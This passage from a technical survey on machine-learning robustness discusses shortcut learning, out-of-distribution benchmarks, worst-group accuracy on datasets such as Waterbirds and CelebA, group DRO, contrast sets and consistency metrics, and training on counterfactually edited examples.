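This reversal occurs only when some labels are wrong, the model fits those wrong labels, and a clue changes between the sources. A 50% noise rate is far higher than in most carefully labelled data. The experiments therefore show one way in-distribution accuracy can fail to predict accuracy elsewhere, and they help explain why it so often does predict it.

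### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut intact

A positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy may also reflect how researchers choose their tests. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most out-of-distribution benchmarks change the data in many ways but don't change the shortcuts in a way that hurts models relying on them. Such a model can then do well on both tests.

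*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2025) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which images of a collapsed lung often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would miss the condition in patients who still need treatment. Testing at a second hospital would not reveal the problem if its X-rays also came mostly from treated patients, even if the scanners and population were different.

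A useful benchmark therefore needs new data in which the link between the shortcut and the label either reverses or becomes weak enough relative to the noise, according to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper. In the equations for mixing two rules, this corresponds to q < a. Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on shortcuts, and show that the rising line disappears when these conditions hold.

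They also audited leading benchmarks and found that most still show a rising line. Among the few that meet the conditions, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can change a correlation without anyone planning it. According to Stanford HAI, they advise researchers to favour benchmarks without a rising line and to avoid averaging results over several datasets, since the average can hide differences between them.

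This is good advice for testing whether a model relies on shortcuts, but it can't settle how well in-distribution accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere in practice, because it keeps only the benchmarks where the two don't rise together. If the changes that occur in real use rarely break a model's shortcuts, the rejected benchmarks are more realistic than the ones kept.

The lack of a linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² fell to 0.44, although the noise didn't reverse a known shortcut. When they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, R² was 0.93.

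### Subsets on which better models do worse

A rising line is an average over all the examples in the second test, and the average could conceal groups of examples with the opposite pattern. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups with a method called OODSelect. It works as follows:

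1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same source, and record which out-of-distribution examples each one gets right.
2. Choose a subset size S and give every example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1.
3. Adjust the weights to minimise corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σs_j)². The second term keeps the total weight close to S.
4. Measure the correlation on the chosen subset again, using models that played no part in the selection.

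The table gives the correlations for some of the larger subsets. The ordinary correlation compares accuracies on the probit scale, and the rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less.

| Out-of-distribution test | Examples chosen | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, chosen examples | Rank correlation, chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 50,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | −0.83 | −0.87 |
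| Online comments, toxic or not | 25,000 of 52,823 | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 30,000 of 129,838 | 0.99 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs | 1,500 of 6,122 | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |

In the most striking result, on X-rays, models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse on 70% of the images but better on the test as a whole. To be more accurate overall, a model must gain more than 2.3 points on the other 21,433 images for every point it loses on those 50,000. At the other extreme, in a collection that tests models on sketches of objects, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation was only 6% of the test.

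OODSelect searches for negative correlations, and with enough examples it could produce one by picking those that the weaker models got right by luck. Measuring the correlation on separate models deals with this, because luck would not carry over to them. For the X-rays, the negative correlation also persisted, though it was weaker, when the selection and the test used different families of networks. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation.

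But only the models are new here. OODSelect picks examples by how models answer them, so it gives no rule for recognising similar examples among new X-rays. The chosen X-rays differ only modestly from the rest in their recorded features. For instance, 68% had a label for certain conditions of the lung's lining, compared with 61% of all the images. For photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what the chosen images had in common. They got answers such as "extreme weather conditions", but found the method unreliable.

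A negative correlation on a subset can also have causes other than a shortcut. If an X-ray has the wrong label, a good model will usually give the true answer and be marked wrong, while a poor model will sometimes match the wrong label by chance. To check for this, Salaudeen and colleagues looked at the 5,000 X-rays that models most often got wrong. The correlation there was −0.40, so wrong labels or general difficulty may explain part of the effect. The 5,000 X-rays that OODSelect selected had a correlation of −0.98, and wrong labels are unlikely to explain a pattern that covers 70% of the test.

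Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that unusual models don't drive their findings. That holds for the X-rays, but at hospital 5 the rank correlation stayed positive at most subset sizes, so the inverse relationship there may depend on a small number of models.

Choosing the subset afterwards therefore weakens the result as a forecast. A hospital can't use the result to identify which patients a better-scoring model will serve worse, or to estimate how many of them it will see. The later choice weakens the result much less as a reply to the objection, which took the rising line as a sign that better-scoring models were not doing worse on any subset. Accuracy on a predefined subgroup would be more useful to a hospital.

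### Question-answering datasets that share shortcuts

In all of these replies, the evidence for shortcuts is the pattern of accuracies. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) measured models' reliance on known shortcuts directly in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* and checked whether out-of-distribution scores reflect it.

Štefánik and colleagues studied models trained on SQuAD, a popular dataset of questions that are answered by picking out words from a given passage. Earlier research had identified five shortcuts that affected these models, such as choosing an answer close to words that also appear in the question. For each shortcut, the researchers split SQuAD's held-out examples into those that the shortcut could solve and those that it couldn't. They measured a model's reliance on the shortcut as the relative drop in its accuracy from the first group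 to the second.

They then ranked the models by average reliance and used Kendall's correlation to compare this ranking with the models' rankings by score on various tests. Kendall's correlation is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Test used to rank the models | Kendall correlation with the ranking by shortcut reliance | Pairs in the same order |
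|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | about 55% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | about 63% |
| SQuAD, the in-distribution test | 0.70 | 85% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | about 88% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% |

Ranking the models by NaturalQuestions was barely better than ordering them at random, and the in-distribution test ranked them far better than either of the two worst out-of-distribution tests. Picking the top model on an unsuitable test could mean choosing one that relied on shortcuts 23% more on average than the most robust model.

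In-distribution accuracy can predict accuracy on other datasets partly because the datasets share shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues found that models trained on SQuAD relied on certain types of shortcut, and that the same network learned to rely on those types when trained on each of the other datasets. It relied on them about five times as much when trained on SearchQA as when trained on SQuAD. A model that has learned such a shortcut from one dataset can use it to score well on another, in which case the second score isn't independent evidence of understanding.

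Shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation. A model trained on TriviaQA, another of the datasets, also relied on shortcuts about five times as much as one trained on SQuAD, yet TriviaQA was the best test for ranking models by robustness. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting makes some datasets poor tests, because models then gain or lose points for how they handle the format.

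The figure of 0.70 for SQuAD probably makes the in-distribution test look slightly better than it is, because the researchers measured reliance on SQuAD's own examples. It also covers only the five shortcuts they knew to look for. Still, it counts in favour of in-distribution accuracy, because among these models a higher ordinary score tended to go with less reliance on known shortcuts. This is expected when the intended rule scores higher than the shortcut on the test, but nobody could have known that this was such a case without measuring reliance separately.

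### Predicting a score and identifying a rule

Much of the dispute comes from confusing whether a model will be accurate elsewhere with whether it reasons correctly. A conservation group choosing between two models for a new set of wildlife cameras wants to know which will make fewer mistakes. If models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tended to be more accurate after earlier changes of camera site, the model with the higher in-distribution accuracy is the sensible choice. It doesn't matter to the group whether that model recognises the animals or their usual backgrounds, as long as the backgrounds stay informative.

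Even this kind of prediction needs some labelled data from the new source, or from a similar change in the data, because the slope and height of the line differ from one change to another. Yu and colleagues used 1,444 models and 29 datasets to test ten methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new data without labels. The methods worked well when the new data was an artificially damaged version of the old, for example with added blur, but generally failed when the data had changed in natural ways.

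A correlation between models' accuracy on two sources, like a high score on one, is weak evidence about which rule a model follows, because a shortcut may work on both. For example, a model meant to detect collapsed lungs may look for the chest tube used to treat them. A hundred X-rays of untreated patients with the condition could reveal more about whether it does this than a million from other hospitals where nearly every such patient already has a tube.

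## What does worst-group accuracy reveal that the average hides?

Patients who have a collapsed lung but no chest tube are a small group in the X-ray data. If researchers record which images show a tube, they can measure the model's accuracy on this group separately.

Each group combines a label with a value of the suspected shortcut. The X-rays therefore have four groups, because the lung is collapsed or not and there is a tube or not. If a_g is a model's accuracy on group g, its worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these:

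worst-group accuracy = min_g a_g.

Researchers define these groups before the test, whereas OODSelect found its subsets afterwards.

### Birds on the wrong background

The best-known dataset for this measure is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on a lake or the sea, and 95% of landbirds are in a forest. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, give the size of each group:

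| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |

A rule that uses only the background is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%) but wrong on every image in the two smallest groups. Those are the only groups where it disagrees with the intended rule.

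The test set has as many birds of each kind on land as on water, which makes the rare groups large enough to score. To get an average that represents the training distribution, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set:

average accuracy = Σ w_g a_g,

where w_g is that share. With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

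Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers average accuracy by less than half a point. Getting all of them wrong would lower it by 1.2 points.

Liu and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 64.9% and an average of 90.7% for ordinary training. The average is probably this low because it counts every test image equally. Waterbirds on land make up 11.1% of the test set, so their 35.1% error rate lowers a plain average by 3.9 points, compared with 0.4 points when each group is weighted by its share of the training set. A developer might already suspect a problem from an average of 90.7%, but would see about 97% if the test images came from the same source as the training images.

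The same thing happens with real photographs. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the suspected shortcut is gender. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or 0.9%. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network averaged 94.8% accuracy but scored only 41.1% on blond men, its worst group. That is worse than guessing between two options, yet the errors on this group lower the average by only about half a point.

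### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group with 1.2% of the examples has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the network's parameters and L_g is the average loss on group g. The method gives each group a weight. At each step, it multiplies the weight of the group it is training on by e^(η·loss), where η is a small constant, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence. This is less demanding than exact learning, which minimises the largest loss on any single input.

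At first, group DRO left worst-group accuracy on CelebA unchanged at 41.1%. The network had fitted practically every training image, including the rare ones of blond men, so every group's training loss was already close to zero. But it hadn't learned anything from those rare images that worked reliably on new ones.

Group DRO worked much better when Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly, for example by stopping early. After one pass through the Waterbirds training set, an ordinary network had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, which is close to what the background rule would score. A network trained with group DRO had almost the same average, 93.2%, but a worst-group accuracy of 86.0%.

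The next table shows results in percent after more careful tuning. The MultiNLI examples are grouped by which of the three labels they have and whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". These words are among the clues that annotators left behind.

| Dataset | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
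| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 63.7 | 93.5 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 47.8 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 66.4 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

In all three cases, the network with the higher in-distribution accuracy did much worse on the rare group.

### The smallest group gives the noisiest score

Rare groups have few test examples, so their scores are imprecise. If a model gets 80 of 100 examples right, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its true accuracy on that group runs from about 71% to 87%. Two models could easily differ by five points on a group this size by chance.

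If the Waterbirds test set had the same mix as the training set, only about 68 of its 5,794 images would show waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues made the images themselves, so they could raise this number to 642. They couldn't do this for CelebA, whose test set has nearly 20,000 faces. The ordinary network's 47.8% accuracy on blond men in that set has a standard error of 3.7 points, which implies that there are roughly 180 of them.

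Taking the minimum also biases the measured score downward. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on each of four groups, and each group has 100 test examples. Its true worst-group accuracy is 90%, but the measured scores will vary by chance, and the lowest of the four will average about 87%. With 64 groups of 100, the lowest will average about 82%. Dividing the data more finely therefore makes a model look worse even if it is equally accurate on every group.

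This bias is far too small to explain a gap like the one between 97.3% and 60.0%. It matters more when someone compares two good models or uses many groups. One solution is to use half of the test data to find the worst group and the other half to measure its accuracy. Publishing every group's score and size also helps readers see how much of a difference might be due to chance.

### A low score can have other causes

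A model can score low on a group without using the shortcut. Liu and colleagues trained and tested an ordinary network on Waterbirds images with the backgrounds removed. The network couldn't use the background, yet its worst-group accuracy was only 85.6%.

Several training methods scored higher than this on the full images, and the best reached 89.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that these methods may be overfitting the benchmark, but class imbalance could also explain the higher scores. Waterbirds appear in 23% of the training images. Methods that give small groups more weight also correct for this imbalance, whereas ordinary training on birds without backgrounds does not.

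Wrong labels can also lower worst-group accuracy. The Waterbirds dataset labels three landbird species as waterbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports that correcting these labels raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%.

It helps to compare groups that share a label. If a network does much worse on waterbirds on land than on waterbirds on water, the rarity of waterbirds can't fully explain the gap.

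### Passing on one clue and using another

High worst-group accuracy is evidence only about the attributes that someone thought to label, though the labels don't have to be perfect. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four attributes that weren't the suspected shortcut, such as smiling. With the resulting 64 groups, group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with gender labels and 37.8% for ordinary training.

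A clue that has no label is harder to deal with. Still, overall accuracy can't fall below worst-group accuracy if the proportions of the groups change but the images within each group stay the same. This guarantee doesn't hold if the images within a group change.

Jo and colleagues altered CelebA so that none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses and all of those in the test set did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original split, while its average accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 92.6%. No man with glasses in the altered training set was blond, so the network may have learned to treat glasses on a man as a sign that his hair wasn't blond. The original four groups could not have revealed this because none of them involves glasses.

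Not every change lowered accuracy as much. When the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 91.7%, 2.4 points below its result on the original split with corrected labels.

Jo and colleagues also propose a training method that allows for such changes. For each training image, it slightly alters the network's internal representation in the direction that raises the loss, and trains the network to give the right answer anyway. The permitted alteration is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the size of the group, because a small sample represents its group less reliably. This raised worst-group accuracy on blond men with glasses to 72.1%, still well below 89.3%.

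### Do larger models do better on the worst group?

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text and can classify an image by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair". *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 of these models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars.

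UrbanCars consists of artificial images of city cars and country cars. It has two possible shortcuts, the background and an extra object such as a traffic light or a cow. Two kinds of car, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight groups. The table shows rank correlations across the models.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
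| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were clearly better on ImageNet, but size barely predicted worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet scores between 83.0% and 85.0% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

Models of different sizes can also differ in other ways, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average, but it was higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13. The effect of size on worst-group accuracy therefore seems unreliable rather than harmful.

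This may be because larger models are better at using context, which helps only when the context points to the right answer. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 in the group where the background and the object both matched the car, and only 0.16 in the group where neither did.

Some of the variation on UrbanCars may have nothing to do with shortcuts. A model that scores the "urban" descriptions slightly higher for cars in general will do badly on country cars against any background. With a different set of descriptions, the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which was still much weaker than on ImageNet. The study also doesn't cover the largest or proprietary models. Its ImageNet accuracy isn't an in-distribution score, because the models weren't trained specifically for that test.

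Better training data may improve worst-group accuracy more than size does. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, versus 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the models in the two averages also differ in design.

### Finding groups without labels

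Labelling every image for every possible shortcut takes a lot of work, and nobody can label a shortcut they haven't thought of. Several methods are therefore designed to find the groups automatically, often from a model's mistakes. If a network first learns the background rule, the birds it misclassifies will mostly be those on the wrong background.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how well this should work. Suppose the shortcut gives the right answer on a share ρ of the examples, and the network departs from the shortcut with a small probability s, whichever group an example is in. With two labels, the share of its errors that come from the rare groups is then

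(1 − s)(1 − ρ) / [ sρ + (1 − s)(1 − ρ) ].

With ρ = 0.95 and s = 0.02, this is about 72%, although the rare groups are only 5% of the data.

The method trains a network and splits each class into an "easy" branch of examples the network got right and a "hard" branch of the rest. It then trains the network to predict both the class and the branch, and can repeat the split. The hard branches received 82.2% of landbirds on water and 73.3% of blond men. In a set of skin-lesion images where coloured patches appear mostly next to benign lesions, the hard branch received only 47.3% of the benign lesions without a patch.

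A branch can contain most of a rare group and still consist mainly of other examples. The easy branch for blond hair kept 74.2% of blond women. At the same rates, the hard branch of the training set would contain about 1,000 blond men and up to 5,900 blond women, so someone looking through it might not realise that gender was the problem.

The method still improved worst-group accuracy a lot, from 63.3% with ordinary training to 88.0% on Waterbirds, and from 40.3% to 86.1% on CelebA. Group DRO, which requires the group labels, reached 90.7% and 89.3%. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if the rare group's features are easy to learn, because the network then makes few mistakes on that group.

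Searching for mistakes also fails if the shortcut never gives a wrong answer in the data. In one version of Waterbirds, every training image has a matching background. Liu and colleagues point out that these images and labels fit the task of telling water from land just as well as the task of classifying the birds. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 56.5% on this version, down from 87.2% on the usual one.

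Liu and colleagues supply the missing information by giving a vision-language model the words "a bird". The model marks the part of each image that fits this description, and their method trains the classifier to rely on that part. Worst-group accuracy on this version was 79.7%, compared with 46.4% for ordinary training. They trained the classifier without group labels, but used labelled validation images from all four groups to decide when to stop.

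## What do contrast sets and counterfactual edits show?

Waterbirds works as a test because Sagawa and colleagues could paste a picture of a duck onto a forest background. A written review has no background to swap, but someone can change a few words in an ordinary test item so that the right answer changes too.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that the creators of a dataset do this by hand:

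1. List the abilities that the dataset should test, such as working out the order of events.
2. Pick items from the ordinary test set.
3. Make small edits to each item that target one of these abilities and usually change the right answer. Leave the rest alone, so that any surface clues stay in place.
4. Score each item together with its edits.

A contrast set is a test item together with edited versions of it. A model's contrast consistency is the share of sets in which it answers every item correctly.

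One of their examples comes from MATRES, a dataset about the order of events. In "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", the picking happened first. Replacing "once" with "before", and changing nothing else, makes it happen second. A rule that ignores the linking word gives both sentences the same answer, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Similarly, any rule that ignores the edited words disagrees with the intended rule on at least one input in every such pair. An ordinary test may contain very few such inputs.

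Most edits took one to three minutes, or about 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 examples. Edits to sentences for grammatical analysis took about 15 minutes each. Gardner and colleagues advise editors not to look at a model's answers while they work, because they would then tailor the edits to that model's quirks.

### Results on ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested one strong model of the time on each. The table shows scores in percent. For DROP and Quoref, the scores on original and edited items include partial credit.

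| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Decide whether a sentence is true of two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Tell positive film reviews from negative ones | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Put two events in order | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Find which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Decide whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
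| DROP | Count, sort and calculate from a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Work out whom or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Apply a passage's cause and effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Judge things like how often an event happens | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Model scores were 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited items. To check whether the edited items were harder, Gardner and colleagues answered some themselves, and nobody answered questions they had edited. Their own scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. Harder or less clear questions may therefore explain almost half of the model's drop on Quoref, but very little of its drop on IMDb.

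The UD English result reveals the most about how the model worked. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, the phrase belongs to "demanded". The parser, a program that analyses grammar, scores 95.7% on a standard test of English grammar, but it got both versions right in only 17.3% of pairs. Its scores imply that it got exactly one right in about 76%, as we would expect if it had a fixed preference for either "demanded" or "talks" and mostly ignored what came after "with".

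### Edits that change the answer and edits that keep it

A test needs edits that change the right answer, to detect when a model ignores something relevant, and edits that preserve the right answer, to detect when it reacts to something irrelevant. Neither kind is enough alone, because a model that calls every review positive would never change its answer after an edit that preserves the right one, and a model that reverses its verdict after any edit would look perfectly responsive to edits that change it.

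Adversarial examples are inputs altered to change a model's answer without changing the right answer. People usually create them by searching for a particular model's weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues call them almost the opposite of contrast sets, whose edits usually change the right answer and don't target a particular model.

Recent language models still react to harmless edits. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and found that rewording changed whether the answer was right on up to 23% of questions. Average accuracy can hide these changes. In *perturber* (2026), swapping easily confused words in science questions left each model's accuracy almost unchanged, but about fifty answers switched between right and wrong.

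In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) put the names of seven groups into the same 421 sentence templates and asked four language models which sentences were hateful. One model, Hy4 Preview, had an accuracy of 95.9%, averaged over hateful and harmless statements. But it missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups.

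Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, used both kinds of edit on logic problems. They changed one logical relation at a time, for example from "left of" to "right of", and used a solver to work out whether the right answer changed. A language model then rewrote the sentence to match. On FOLIO, a set of problems about whether a conclusion follows from some premises, Gemma 3 27B's accuracy hardly changed after an edit that kept the answer, going from 81.2% to 82.1%. Yet the model's answers to 16% of the edited problems changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

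When a single edit changed the right answer, Gemma's accuracy fell by 23.3 points, and it gave the old answer to 27.5% of these problems. Thatikonda and colleagues suggest that models may partly rely on familiar questions and answers, but some mistakes will match the old answer by chance because there are only three possible answers. Across seven fairly small models, accuracy on FOLIO fell by between 4.7 and 29.3 points. Qwen3 4B lost only 0.3 points on a second set of problems, about putting objects in order, so the weakness depends on the task as well as the model.

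### Why consistency is lower even without a shortcut

A model is consistent on a set only if it gets every member right, so its consistency is usually lower than its accuracy. If a model is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get both members of a pair right 81% of the time (0.9²) and all members of a set of five right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A fall from 90% to 59% therefore doesn't show that the model uses a shortcut.

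For pairs, independent mistakes would give a consistency of a_o × a_e, where a_o is accuracy on the originals and a_e is accuracy on the edits. Five of the ten datasets have exactly one edit per set, so we can make the comparison:

| Dataset | Expected from independent mistakes | Observed consistency |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 79.0% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| ROPES | 15.5% | 17.6% |
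| MC-TACO | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| UD English | 29.8% | 17.3% |

Only the parser's consistency is far below the expected figure. The gaps for the other datasets are small and may arise partly because the published accuracies on the originals may include items that have no edited versions.

Wang and Song found the same thing with recent models. DeepSeek Flash classified 95.5% of original film reviews correctly and 92.0% of versions that people had edited to reverse the verdict. If its mistakes on the two versions were independent, it would classify both correctly in 87.9% of pairs (0.955 × 0.920), and it did so in 87.7%. Across the four models and several kinds of pairs, predicted and observed pair accuracy never differed by more than 0.8 percentage points, so pair accuracy added almost no information beyond the two separate accuracies.

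They propose reporting the correlation of mistakes within pairs instead:

φ = (P − a_o·a_e) / √( a_o(1 − a_o)·a_e(1 − a_e) ),

where P is the share of pairs with both members right. If φ is 0, the mistakes are uncorrelated. If it is positive, they tend to occur together. If it is negative, a model that gets one member right is less likely to get the other right.

In a task with two possible answers, a model that ignores every answer-changing edit gets exactly one member of each pair right, so φ is −1. The parser's scores give a φ of about −0.52, which shows that it often ignored the edit. On the film reviews, φ stayed between −0.10 and 0.10 for all four of Wang and Song's models.

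The correlation is also useful for edits that preserve the answer. When each pair was a statement and a version with altered spelling, Hy4 had a φ of 0.55, because it often missed the same hateful statements in both versions. Its mistakes were rare, so pair accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than independence would predict, a gap that would be easy to overlook.

A model can ignore some edits and still have a φ near zero. Some reviews are long or vague, which makes both versions hard and pushes φ up. This can cancel out the negative correlation from the ignored edits.

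Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, had already pointed out that consistency is hard to interpret without accuracy. If a model gets a answers right on n pairs, the number of consistent pairs, c, must be at least a − n (or zero, if that is negative) and at most a/2, rounded down. They count all the ways in which the a right answers could fall among the 2n items. The share of these with exactly c consistent pairs is

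C(n, c) · C(n − c, a − 2c) · 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things from n. Their measure, relative consistency, is the share of all these arrangements that have no more consistent pairs than the model does.

For example, one model tested on 100 pairs might have 65% accuracy and 45% consistency, and another 75% and 55%. The second is better for most purposes, but its relative consistency is 37%, compared with 93% for the first. Johnson and Marasović also applied the measure to the contrast sets from 2020. The parser and the ROPES model have almost the same consistency, but the parser's relative consistency is close to 0 and the ROPES model's is 97.8%. The calculation assumes that all items are equally difficult, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is unrealistic.

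Edited items still provide new information, because a model's accuracy on them can be far lower than its ordinary test score. Scoring the items in pairs adds little to that in most of these cases.

### Edits whose right answer is unclear

A wrong answer to an edited item counts against a model only if the item's label is correct. Changing a few words in a negative review often leaves traces of the old opinion. Wang and Song found that all four models misclassified the same 170 of about 4,880 texts. If the models' mistakes were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Of the 170, 83 were negative reviews that people had edited to make them positive, and the models' explanations mentioned leftover criticism or sarcasm.

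These explanations may not describe how the models reached their answers, and four models can share a weakness. But some of the labels are probably debatable, and if so, a model that reads carefully enough to notice the sarcasm is marked wrong.

Edits meant to preserve the answer can also change it. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) swapped the groups named in online comments and had a language model check the results. The model judged that about half of the swaps changed how toxic the comment was. A comment that relies on a stereotype about one group may make little sense about another. Wang and Song's templates avoid much of this problem because the same label applies to every version.

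### Training on edited examples

If edited examples expose a model's shortcuts, training on those examples might stop the model from relying on the shortcuts. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. Workers also revised SNLI sentence pairs to fit each of the other two labels. Other workers checked the revised pairs, and the researchers discarded about 9% of them. The whole project cost about $10,800.

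A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews correctly classified 80.0% of original test reviews but only 51.0% of revised ones. When trained on both kinds, it correctly classified 83.7% of the original test reviews and 87.3% of the revised ones. In the original reviews, words like "romantic" predicted a positive verdict and words like "horror" a negative one. The workers who revised the reviews had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data they appeared about equally often with both verdicts and no longer helped predict the verdict.

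The result was even clearer for the sentence pairs, where a classifier that received only the hypothesis was right on 69.0% of original pairs but 15.4% of pairs with a revised premise. Each original has two revisions, one for each of the other labels, and the classifier gives all three pairs the same answer because the hypothesis doesn't change. If that answer is right for the original, it is wrong for both revisions, and if it is wrong for the original, it is right for one of the two. Its expected accuracy on the revisions is therefore half of the 31% of originals it got wrong, or 15.5%, which is very close to the observed 15.4%.

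Training on the revised reviews also improved accuracy on other datasets. BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews after training on a mix of original and revised film reviews, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of originals. The mix also gave higher accuracy in most of the other comparisons, which included Twitter posts and Yelp reviews.

However, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) found no such benefit on natural language inference. It compared two versions of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, one trained on 8,300 examples that included revisions and the other on 8,300 ordinary examples. The two did about equally well on MultiNLI, but the version trained on revisions did worse on a test that added "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which leaves the right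 answer unchanged. The revisions may not have helped because they repeat much of the original text. The revised data had about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data.

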